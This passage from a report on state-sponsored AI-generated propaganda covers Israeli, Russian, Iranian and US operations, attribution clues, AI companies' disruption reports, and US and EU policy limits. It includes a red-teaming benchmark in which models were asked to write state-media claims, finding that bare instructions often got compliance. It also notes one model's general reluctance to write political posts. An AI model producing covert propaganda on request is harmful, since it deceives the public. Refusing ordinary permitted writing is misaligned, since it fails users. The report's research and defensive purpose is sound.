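Russia's intentions towards chatbots have to be inferred, but Israel's are documented in filings with the US Justice Department. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, an American firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered with the department as an agent working for Israel. Its filings describe a $6 million contract, arranged through the advertising company Havas, for a campaign aimed at Americans. Most of the content was meant for young people on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. The firm also promised websites and other content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

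The filings show what the firm offered to do, but they don't establish whether any chatbot's answers changed. They are public because American law requires agents of foreign governments to register. The law also requires agents to label the material they distribute, but a label at the foot of a web page does little to inform someone who reads a chatbot's summary instead. Retrieval could therefore make openly sponsored material look independent, even if the firm followed every rule.

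Americans were the target, so their exposure would not be spillover. But a website written to influence ChatGPT could also affect its answers to users in other countries. An Israeli who asked in English about the war in Gaza could receive the framing that the Israeli government had paid to put in front of Americans.

### Could a covert operation come home this way?

The studies of Russian propaganda tested foreign influence, and Li's team counted outlets that a public database already lists as state media. None of this research shows propaganda from a secret operation returning to the sponsor's own public through a chatbot. China's scripted articles are closer in one respect, because newspaper readers could not see that the government had written them, but the government meant them for Chinese readers from the start.

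Outlets of the U.S. Agency for Global Media account for about 9.2 million of the English pages in Li's data, counting repeats. By law the agency may not seek an American audience, yet developers can use the dataset to train chatbots for Americans. A chatbot trained on a Voice of America article might repeat its claims to them without naming the broadcaster, although the American government never hid its role in publishing those claims.

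The Pentagon-linked news sites would make a better test because their disclosure is so vague. A researcher would have to show that a chatbot brought their material to Americans who had not been looking for it. The exchanges in which Grok checked the sites' posts without naming the sponsor don't show this, because the users had already seen the posts on X.

Testing whether chatbots retrieve the material for American users would require a set of claims that appeared on the sites and almost nowhere else. A researcher in the United States could ask several chatbots ordinary questions on those subjects, record which pages they retrieved, and repeat the questions with the sites and any copies blocked. If the answers changed, retrieval had brought the material back to the United States. Testing whether the material also reached users through training data would be harder, but a researcher could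 train two copies of a small open model, one with the articles and one without, much as Waight's team did with Chinese news. Neither test would show how many Americans ask such questions, which only the chatbot companies can measure.

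## Tracing the sponsor of generated propaganda, 2024 to 2026

Even a test that traced a chatbot's answer to one website would not reveal who had paid for the website. Containment depends on identifying that sponsor. Americans cannot discount a claim as their own government's unless someone has identified the source of the money. Congress cannot enforce section 398, its ban on clandestine military operations designed to influence Americans, against a military command it has not connected to the posts. The identification also has to come quickly. Filipinos did not learn who had attacked the Chinese vaccine until four years after the posts began, long after most of them had decided whether to take it.

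### Generated, coordinated or sponsored by a state

Investigators can establish that a machine generated a text, that one group controls a set of accounts, or that a particular state is responsible. Each finding needs its own evidence because none implies the others, though people often treat them as one.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a Kenyan user who generated political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The coordinated tweets praised the energy minister and were meant to look like spontaneous comments. Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. The user ran the same routine for retail brands.

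A state can also run an operation with little AI-generated text. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that a research centre in Latin America published mostly original work by local employees, who apparently did not know that Russians controlled it. A detector of AI text would have flagged little of their work.

Identifying who runs an influence operation may not reveal who paid for it. In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on covert influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). It covered five operations, including one run by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. Within a week the *New York Times* identified the alleged client, reporting that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs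 had paid STOIC for a campaign aimed partly at American lawmakers. The ministry denied this.

### Which clues survive

Investigators used to rely heavily on operators' mistakes. Russian speakers writing in English often leave out "the" and "a", operators paste the same sentence into many accounts, and a reverse image search can find the real owner of a stolen profile photo. Generative AI easily removes most of these mistakes. Even the aligned eyes that showed the faces in *Unheard Voice* were generated were a flaw of an older kind of image generator.

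| Clue | Effect of generative AI | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Much weaker | The operator's native language |
| Copied text | Weaker, because a model can reword every copy | Coordination |
| Reused photos | Weaker, because every face can be new | A false identity |
| Posting times | Little change | Coordination, sometimes a time zone |
| Hosting and website registration | Little change | Coordination, sometimes the operator |
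| Payments and advertising records | Little change | The contractor or sponsor |
| Leaked prompts | New | Generation and the operator's aims |
| Model style | New | Generation, perhaps the family of model |
| An AI company's account records | New | The operator's methods, sometimes the employer |

One network in Anthropic's report had about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, so the slant of the articles would not have helped an investigator identify one sponsor. But the operators registered the site addresses from France within ten weeks and ran all the sites from a single setup. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising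 agency, but could not confirm who the agency's customers were.

Payments can help identify an operation's sponsor, because operators who run their own models need hardware that somebody has to pay for. On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. According to the Treasury, Russian military intelligence had paid for a network of at least 100 websites, a server that generated propaganda, and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server. The Treasury did not publish the records behind its findings, so outsiders could not check them, whereas anyone could look up the contractor's advertising records in the case of the seven Pentagon-linked sites.

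### *Propaganda Forensics*

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the new clues. The researchers collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites, many of which impersonated real news outlets. The sites belonged to a pro-Russian campaign that the French agency Viginum and Insikt Group, the research arm of an American security company, had exposed in 2025. They compared these articles with 2,385 from the French newspaper group Ouest-France, covering the same twelve months.

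The researchers first looked for prompts that the operators had published by mistake. They used a language model to search the articles, and it flagged 238 of them, or 9 per cent, across 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles, the text included comments on the instructions given to the model that wrote it. Another category, with 81 articles, was text written in the voice of a persona, such as an expert "with over 30 years of experience", and 42 articles contained stray English.

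One article ended with a complete checklist of ten instructions, each with a note on how the model had carried it out. The model had to rewrite a source article in French without mentioning other media, condemn President Macron, President Zelensky and Ukraine's military leaders, and speak well of President Putin. The rest of the collection is consistent with these instructions. On average, 11 per cent of the sentences in the campaign's articles contained quotations, compared with 32 per cent in the newspaper articles. About 10 per cent of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5 per cent of the newspaper articles.

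The researchers then tried to identify the model. Their method assumes that a language model asked to rewrite a text will change less if a machine wrote it, because the wording already resembles its own. They measured the similarity between each original and its rewrite as

1 − (number of character edits ÷ length of the longer text).

If a rewrite changes 400 characters of a 1,000-character text and keeps its length, the score is 0.6. Insikt Group had suspected three models from Meta's Llama 3 family of generating the campaign's articles. If it was right, those models should have changed the campaign's articles less than the newspapers' articles.

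All three did, but so did two of the four comparison models, Mistral and a model based on it. The gap was largest for Mistral. Of the other two, Gemma showed the reverse and Qwen showed no significant difference. The result therefore supports the claim that Llama 3 was used but does not rule out Mistral.

The study compares averages across thousands of articles, so it does not establish how accurate the method would be on a single one. The overall difference between the two collections was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores that the rest of the statistical model left unexplained. The collections differ in style and purpose as well as authorship, and a model might make fewer changes to vague prose with few quotations, whoever wrote it. A stronger test would add French articles known to have come from each candidate model. The search for leaked prompts has a similar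 weakness, since the researchers did not check its results against a set labelled by people. The rewriting test needed about 95 hours of processing on a graphics chip for each model.

The leaked checklist is much better evidence that the text was AI-generated than the rewriting scores, but neither identifies a state sponsor. Anyone can download Llama 3, and a forger who wanted to blame Moscow could leave behind an order to praise Putin. The case for Russian responsibility rests on earlier investigations of the network, whose findings the leaked instructions support.

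### What AI companies can see

Outsiders usually work backwards from published posts, but an AI company can see the operator's requests, including unpublished drafts and internal documents. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that discussed how they avoided detection. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an earlier operation that generated marketing text offering "fake social media campaigns", which matched its online activity.

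An AI company still sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different companies' models at different stages, so one company may see the drafting and another the images. Neither sees what an operator generates with a model on the operator's own server. A company also has trouble telling whether an operator published a draft, let alone whether the draft persuaded anyone.

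Outsiders can seldom check the companies' evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced a ban on accounts of Russian origin that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute defended its legitimacy as a think tank. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's website listed an expert who had not known it was using her name, and others who had died before the institute was founded. This confirmed that the site was deceptive, but only OpenAI could see where the accounts promoting it came from.

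### OpenAI's "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed one operation from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators, whom OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", used a fake persona named Mia Clark to run the research centre whose employees were unwitting. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to unnamed superiors. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that these reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, which persuaded OpenAI that the Russians controlled the centre.

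The operators also made forgeries. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released fake audio of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it. In the same month, by their own account, they used a false email address to pose as education officials in Lima. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose followers killed many Poles during the Second World War. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The story may have spread to Poland unintentionally, but the subject suited Polish readers so well that the operators may have had them in mind.

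OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a Russian agency, but it noted that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more than about any other Russian organisation. The operators might be Politology employees, but contractors or rivals might also ask about it this often.

The Iranian operators used seven false bylines to pitch English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles on about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped make the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Without language errors to hint at their origin, the articles were easier to place. OpenAI thought the operators resembled a commercial firm for hire but could not identify the firm, so the Iranian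 government's responsibility remains unproven.

OpenAI rated both operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material confined to one community on one platform, to six. It gave the Russian operation a five, its highest rating so far. It gave the Iranian operation's articles a four and its social media comments a two. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale before joining OpenAI, reserved five for material that prominent people amplify and six for material that prompts a change in policy or a call to violence. A high rating means that a story spread widely, but does not measure how many people believed it. The rating also depends on linking the story to the operators, who sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

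### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Operation | Whom Anthropic identified | Link to a state | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A local media coordinator for Politology | Russia | 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company, France | None found | 2 |
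| Election platform in Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | None established | 2 |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Four individual users | Russian state outlets | None given |
| Campaign plans and personas | Users at three Iranian propaganda institutions | Iran | 3 |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | One person | None found | 3 |
| Impersonation of an activist to reach Iranians | Staff of an exiled opposition group's media | None reported | 2 |
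| Political tweets in Kenya | One user, not named | None found | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One user | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 |

Only four of the nine campaigns have a reported link to a state, although most looked like something a state might run. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to invent stories favouring the Awami League, a party out of power. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the stories.

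The case in the Central African Republic is unusually well supported because All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that follows the mercenary group, gave Anthropic the tip and independently confirmed who was involved. The user wrote scripts for a local radio station and contracts requiring its staff to be loyal to "Russia and its contingent". Anthropic linked the user to Politology, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have controlled since late 2023.

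The Emirati case depends more on trusting Anthropic's account. The user kept a standing file of instructions that named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, and paid for a network of about 300 fake accounts. But a consultant hoping for a contract might also address plans to officials who had never asked for them. Anthropic still linked the operation to Emirati officials "with high confidence", presumably based on evidence beyond the file.

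### Have they reported the United States or its allies?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both exposed operators in countries allied with the United States. OpenAI named the Israeli company in 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. Anthropic named companies in France and Turkey. It also linked an operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American security partner but not a treaty ally. Neither company appears to have publicly attributed an operation to the US government.

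There may have been no American operations for the companies to find, since American units could be using other companies' models or running open ones on their own computers. But the companies' methods also make foreign adversaries easier to catch. OpenAI blocks access from Russia and Anthropic from Iran, so operators there have to disguise their location, which can itself attract attention, while a contractor in Florida can log in normally. A company might also regard a government customer's work as permitted and so have no banned account to report.

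OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes the company's mission as including the disruption of "authoritarian regimes and their proxies". This priority may also make the company less likely to find operations by democratic governments. A company that did find an American operation might raise it privately, as Facebook did with the Pentagon in 2020. American companies can publish such findings, as Meta did two years later when it named people associated with the US military. But the absence of one from OpenAI and Anthropic is only weak evidence that American agencies have not used their models for covert influence.

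### False blame and real evidence called fake

Operators can frame someone else. During Alabama's 2017 Senate election, American political operatives created fake Russian-looking accounts to make it seem that Russia supported the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. Generative AI makes such imitation easier, because a model can supply the language errors that investigators once took as a sign of a foreign author. Investigators should therefore give more weight to payments and servers than to anything an operator can type.

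Generated fakes also help people deny real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, though thousands of people had attended and many had filmed it. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend". Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested for this benefit in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation won back some support from people who had read about the scandal, but generally not from people who had seen a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing generated video was common, so video may now offer less protection against false denials. A government could also dismiss a leaked order or a recording of its own officers as fake.

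### The offices that closed in 2025

On 1 November 2024, four days before the US presidential election, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned that Russian influence actors had made a video of a supposed Haitian immigrant claiming to vote repeatedly in Georgia. The video had begun to spread only the day before. In 2025 the Trump administration closed or cut back all three agencies' teams for tracking foreign influence.

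Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force on 5 February, saying this would free resources for more urgent work and reduce the risk of political abuse. Bondi also limited criminal charges under the law on foreign agents to conduct resembling traditional espionage. This weakened the threat of prosecution behind the rules that require firms such as Clock Tower X to disclose their foreign clients. The same month, CISA put on leave staff who had worked on election disinformation. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that other offices would absorb the core work of the Foreign Malign Influence Center. She called the center redundant and accused it of helping to justify censorship.

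The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda abroad, closed in December 2024 because Congress did not renew its authority. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its smaller successor in April 2025. Rubio said the office had cost more than $50 million a year and spent millions silencing Americans.

Critics replied that the offices watched foreign governments. James Rubin, who had led the Global Engagement Center, compared the closure to unilateral disarmament. Emerson Brooking, the former Pentagon adviser, argued that the intelligence centre's job was to prevent duplication by coordinating the other agencies.

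The administration's concern had some basis. In 2021 the Global Engagement Center gave $100,000 to the Global Disinformation Index, which later listed the ten American news sites it considered most at risk of spreading disinformation, all of them conservative or libertarian. The center said its grant was for work abroad, but money meant to counter foreign propaganda had still helped an organisation that was discouraging advertisers from funding part of the American press. That would justify a ban on funding groups that rate American media, but it is a poor reason to stop identifying Russian videos, which an agency can do without asking anyone to remove them. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to federal contacts with social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused the restrictions on their posts. The Court did not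 decide whether the contacts were lawful.

Closing these offices left Americans with fewer official sources to tell them whether an anonymous campaign is foreign. They now depend more on journalists, researchers and companies, who usually cannot obtain bank records or intercepted messages. The closures did not directly make a Pentagon operation harder to expose, because none of the offices was responsible for telling Americans about their own government's propaganda.

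## The limits democracies set on their own generated propaganda, 2023 to 2026

Because investigators can take years to expose an operation, the limits a democratic government accepts beforehand matter a great deal. Some writers want democracies to give up deception altogether, while others would allow it after case-by-case review. Advocates of AI agents want the United States to compete more freely with Russia and China.

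### Giving up deception

The best-known case for abstaining is in *What Is Disinformation?*, the introduction to the political scientist Thomas Rid's 2020 history of the subject. Rid argues that disinformation damages the country that produces it as well as its victims, and that no country can "excel at disinformation and at democracy at the same time". In his view, a large secret bureaucracy that deceives people for years will organise its culture around deceiving them well, and this undermines the legitimacy of government at home.

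Rid counts accurate material as disinformation if its source is hidden. In 1960 Soviet intelligence produced a pamphlet about real lynchings in the American South and distributed it in more than a dozen African countries in the name of a fake African American group. A government that gave up disinformation in Rid's sense would therefore have to stop hiding its sponsorship as well as stop lying.

Some evidence supports the argument about culture. Canadian officers brought habits from Afghanistan into their pandemic planning, and members of an Israeli department for influencing foreigners ended up running a channel for Israelis. But Rid also thinks that weakened democracies give in to disinformation more easily, so the damage could precede the deception. Rid is also generous to the United States. He writes that American intelligence retreated from disinformation "almost completely" around 1961,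 yet the CIA sponsored more than 200 books in 1967 and planted stories against Allende in 1970, concealing their source whether or not they were accurate.

Abstaining from deception limits the harm from spillover better than the alternatives do. An American who comes across an accurate, labelled article meant for Iraqis has not been deceived. A newspaper or chatbot may drop the label when it repeats the article, but the sponsor has not hidden it.

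The drawback is that the government loses readers who would ignore anything from Washington. A complete ban would also cover ruses against enemy forces, which the law of war permits, so a workable version would probably exempt them. In *Democratic Offense Against Disinformation*, Polyakova and Fried (2020) look for ways to go on the offensive without lying, such as sanctions on propagandists and support for the independent journalists who expose them.

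### Reviewing each deepfake

In *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian also advise that governments generally avoid using deepfakes. But they expect officials to consider it, and they list seven things to weigh first: whether the deepfake is likely to work, its audience, the harm it could do, the law, the nature of the target, the goal, and how easily others could trace it to the government. They also propose an approval process that includes a wide range of views.

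Brookings (2023), another think tank, had already suggested a "Deepfakes Equities Process", loosely modelled on the procedure American agencies use to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for spying. It also wanted the United States and its allies to consider a code of conduct. It reasoned that security officials will have strong incentives to use deepfakes, especially in a war, whatever anyone advises. If so, a government with no procedure will improvise one in an emergency.

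Because the list includes the audience, reviewers could ask who else might see a deepfake. Traceability is harder to weigh. An untraceable deepfake spares the government a diplomatic row, but any Americans who see it have no way to discover that their own government made it. A review that treats low traceability simply as an advantage would therefore approve the material most likely to deceive voters if it reached them.

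Volume is another problem, because a committee that can examine one fake video of a general could not examine every item in a large automated campaign. It could only approve the campaign as a whole, which is roughly what the military's existing process does.

Reviewers also need the power to stop an operation. State Department officials objected to the campaign against Chinese vaccines but could not block it. There is no public sign that the United States has adopted either proposal.

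### The case for AI agents

In *Channeling Augustus*, a 2025 commentary also published by CSIS, Yayboke argues that the United States underuses AI for offensive information operations. Yayboke sees the main benefit of AI agents as finding the right audience and moment. Some agents would map the websites and platforms that people use in a censored country and estimate which sources are influential. Others would collect and check what appears there, alert commanders to changes and suggest when to publish. They could also write the messages. Humans would control the process at several points.

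Major Austin Coombs, a PSYOP officer, made a related argument in a 2024 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Commands and embassies ask for more PSYOP teams than the army can supply, so the teams split into small groups that cover large areas. Generative AI would let these groups reach more audiences and test messages on simulated audiences. Coombs also wants clearer policies on acceptable uses, because the current ones often lack detail.

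The shortage of staff is a better argument than Coombs's example of the danger, a generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon from May 2023. Coombs presents the image as part of Russia's strategy, but nobody has publicly shown that Russia made it, and the main share index fell by only about 0.3 per cent in response before quickly recovering.

Yayboke applies the intent test again. Yayboke thinks the United States "should not deploy these agentic information operations tools domestically", but does not discuss what should happen when a message for foreigners reaches Americans. The omission matters because Americans could read messages that are unfair by design. Yayboke also thinks the United States need not "play fair" against foreign targets, though it should reduce the risk to civilians and never encourage harm to them.

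The proposal might still reduce spillover, since narrowly aimed messages are less likely to spread. Agents that simulate thousands of outcomes could also simulate the effect on an American audience with little extra effort, but neither article suggests this. Yayboke is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a company that analyses online opinion, and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

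### Commentators on the Pentagon's staff

All three positions concern messages for foreigners, but the main American controversy of summer 2026 involved messages for Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon secretly installs military influencers in civilian roles* (2026), a reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation, identified three retired colonels who had held civilian posts at the Pentagon without telling their readers. On X, Kurt Schlichter had nearly 620,000 followers, Thomas Anderson (who writes as "Cynical Publius") more than 323,000, and Rob Maness more than 135,000.

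There is good evidence that they held the posts. Pentagon records from late August listed Schlichter and Maness as assigned to the office of Anthony Tata, the under secretary for personnel and readiness, with active civilian email addresses. Earlier records listed Anderson there too. Much less is known about their pay and duties. A database marked Schlichter as a "highly qualified expert", a status that may be paid or unpaid. The *Post* could not establish when any of the appointments began.

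The same week the records listed Maness as an employee, he published an article on officer training that called Hegseth's outrage "justified" and did not mention a government job. In July the *Post* itself had printed a letter from Maness defending Hegseth's policy on fellowships, without knowing of any connection. Schlichter told followers on X that they were lucky to have Hegseth.

Joel Valdez, a Pentagon spokesman, would not comment on the men's pay, roles or terms. Schlichter and Maness did not respond. After the article appeared, Anderson said he had been a special government employee until 26 July and worked only on a task force reviewing the military's war colleges. He said no government source had ever paid him for his writing. Two people familiar with the task force confirmed that all three men had visited the Army War College for it in May, which supports at least the first part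 of his account.

### Who paid for the opinion?

The legal question is whether the Pentagon spent public money on the commentary. The Education Department had hired a columnist to praise its schools policy but did not require him to tell his audience that it was paying him. In *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005), GAO found that this was covert propaganda and violated the Antideficiency Act.

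GAO's *Department of Defense-Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009) cleared the Pentagon's television analysts because the department had not paid for their opinions or hidden the programme, which the *New York Times* had described as early as 2006. The second reason does not apply to the 2026 case, because the appointments were secret.

If the colonels drew a salary only for work on the task force, their posts were probably private speech, even if they were useful to Hegseth. If an official asked for a post, supplied its text or counted writing it as work, the case would look much more like Williams's. Only contracts, time records and messages could show which happened, and no published ruling appears to have settled the question. Protect Democracy notes that prosecutors have five years to bring charges under the Antideficiency Act, so the question could remain open after the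 present administration leaves office.

The colonels addressed Americans, in English, about American policy, and worked for a personnel office that has nothing to do with PSYOP, so none of this was spillover. It was not redirection either, unless evidence appears that the Pentagon used methods or staff from its foreign operations. Only the colonels' jobs were secret, so one line in an X profile disclosing the job would have dealt with most of the problem. Even a perfect barrier between foreign and domestic messages would not have affected them.

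According to The UnPopulist, a political commentary site, Jennica Pounds, another influencer with an undisclosed Pentagon job, had used her platform to attack Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, with whom Hegseth had clashed. Readers could have mistaken her attacks for an outsider's view because they didn't know she worked for one side of the dispute.

### An advertisement that named its sponsor

Labelling a government advertisement does not settle every objection to it. On 23 September 2026 Fox News broadcast a 30-second advertisement in which a singer repeated the words "love me" over images of President Trump. Its disclaimer read "Paid for by the U.S. Government". Committee on House Administration Democrats (2026) called the advertisement partisan and demanded to know which law authorised the spending.

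The government had disclosed its role, so the argument moved to GAO's other two categories, partisan material and self-praise. *A Fish Out of Water*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, criticizes GAO for applying the ban only to covert propaganda, an approach it considers inadequate for social media. The article overstates this, since GAO has also found violations in purely partisan work. Still, GAO rarely finds violations and gives agencies wide discretion to defend their policies.

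Even the disclaimer may not have been enough, because under the standard GAO set out in 2009, a message has to identify the agency that paid for it. Neither "The U.S. Government" nor the similar wording on the Pentagon-linked news sites does that.

### Bringing back the Smith-Mundt ban

Some members of Congress want to undo the 2012 amendment that let Americans obtain material made for foreigners. In late 2025, Senator Mike Lee of Utah introduced a bill to do this, the Charlie Kirk Act, named after a conservative activist murdered that September. It has not become law and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

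The bill's supporters have a fair point that a ban on distribution is easier to enforce than a ban on intentions. But simply restoring the old law would restrict only the State Department and the civilian broadcasters, not the Pentagon's news sites, its fake accounts or the colonels.

### Labels, and an exemption for armies

A labeling rule would deal with hidden sponsors more directly, and the United States already has a strict one for ready-made news stories. A 2005 law, quoted in an opinion of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, bars agencies from producing such a story unless its own text or audio discloses who prepared or paid for it. A notice inside the story is more likely to be copied along with it than one on an "About" page. But the law covers only stories "intended for broadcast or distribution in the United States", so a fake news report intended for Iraqis needs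 no notice, even if an American station picks it up.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes broader duties. Under Article 50, developers must mark generated text, images, sound and video so that machines can detect them. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same applies to generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market a little longer to add the marks.

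The labels would show that a machine made something but not who paid for it, so a labelled article could still come from an army, a newspaper or a teenager.

Armies do not have to label their deepfakes. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems insofar as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private contractor. EU governments insisted that national security was their own responsibility, and a label would defeat the purpose of a deepfake meant to mislead an enemy commander.

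The exclusion, like the intent test, depends on purpose. Suppose the French army generates a video for people in Mali and it spreads to Paris. The purpose is still military, so the army would not have to label the video for French viewers, though French doctrine would forbid aiming it at them. If a ministry then reused the video to win support at home, the exclusion would probably no longer apply. A developer that sells the same video generator to the public still has to build in the machine-readable mark, but a military customer could ask for a version without it.

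### What AI companies permit

AI companies can prohibit government uses that the law allows. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but it kept its ban on disinformation campaigns. OpenAI had removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. Its October 2025 policy requires customers to get the company's approval before using its services for national security or intelligence work.

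The Pentagon has since pushed for looser terms. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in response, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI's agreement with the department permits lawful uses, with restrictions that also focus on surveillance and weapons, and propaganda hardly came up in the public dispute.

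That is a significant gap, because a company that permits "any lawful use" sets no limits beyond those in the law. Since 2019 American law has treated clandestine military influence operations as traditional military activities. A contractor could lawfully use a model to run fake personas in Manila if the purpose was foreign and the right official had approved. The full contracts are not public, and some may contain stricter terms.

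Companies would also struggle to enforce a stricter term, since they may see little of what happens on a classified network. Special Operations Command, which wants AI agents for this work, could choose a supplier with fewer objections or run an open model itself.

### How readily models write state propaganda

Written terms matter less if the model itself refuses to write propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse, using claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed media and officials. Its monitoring system collects about a million items a week and extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them. Each week, 17 models are asked to write social media posts promoting 50 new claims.

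They phrase each request in four ways, from a bare instruction to write a post to a scenario in which the model plays a news influencer or campaigner. Another model then classifies each reply by whether it kept, strengthened, weakened or left out the claim. Its main classification matched human judgments 92.3 per cent of the time.

For comparison, the researchers asked for posts about 50 harmless facts, such as the growth of China's economy, and 50 well-supported claims critical of China. The table gives the July 2026 results for seven of the models.

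| Model | Promoted the state's claim | Made the claim worse | Promoted a harmless fact | Promoted a claim critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | Under 1% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 1% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 0% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64% | 2% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 4% | 96% | 18% |
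| Ministral 14B | 91% | 62% | 96% | 98% |

The second column is a subset of the first. Ministral, a small model from the French company Mistral, often added invented details that made a claim more alarming. The model that judged the replies is also from Mistral, so this result is unlikely to reflect bias towards the company's own models. Model size did not explain the differences. The bare instruction worked better than the elaborate scenarios, so an operator does not need a clever prompt.

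Claude Haiku scored low partly because it was generally reluctant to write political posts. The Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek readily wrote about harmless facts but seldom about claims that would embarrass Beijing. Kimi's developer blocked 55 of 200 requests about such claims before they reached the model.

The benchmark includes no American, French or Israeli claims. Its requests were all in English and never mentioned that a state was behind them, so it measures how easily someone can use a model to write the posts, not whether the model would still write them if told they were for a government. It also doesn't measure whether anyone would believe the posts.

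The last column may be the most informative for democracies. The Pentagon-linked site Entorno Diario published mostly accurate articles that criticised China, which is close to what the researchers asked for in that comparison. Models from American and French developers complied with between 55 and 98 per cent of those requests. A model can refuse to write an invented story about a bioweapon, but Entorno Diario's slant came largely from its choice of subjects, which a model that sees one request at a time is unlikely to notice. *InfoOps Bench* could test this by adding claims from democratic governments and comparing requests that differ only in the country they serve.

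### Where the limits stood in December 2026

| Limit | Status | Effect on accidental exposure at home |
|---|---|---|
| US bans on propaganda spending | In force, one permanent and one renewed each year | None if the purpose is foreign |
| US ban on clandestine military influence aimed at Americans | In force since 2022 | None if the design is foreign |
| US duty to manage the risk of exposure | In force since 2019 | Requires a process but sets no maximum |
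| Restored Smith-Mundt ban | Bill not passed | Would not cover the military |
| French military doctrine | Published in 2021 | No public limit |
| EU labelling duties | In force since August 2026, with a delay for some older systems | Military uses exempt |
| Review process for deepfakes | Proposal | Reviewers would consider the audience |
| AI companies' terms | Differ by contract, most of them secret | No published limit |

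None of these limits requires a government to find out how many of its own people saw a message meant for foreigners. Mirrlees (2025), in *The Militarization of Social Media Platforms*, writes that American operations have "surely reached and influenced" people in the United States. The operations almost certainly reached people there, but nobody has the figures to establish that they influenced anyone.

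### Counting exposure, reporting it and correcting it

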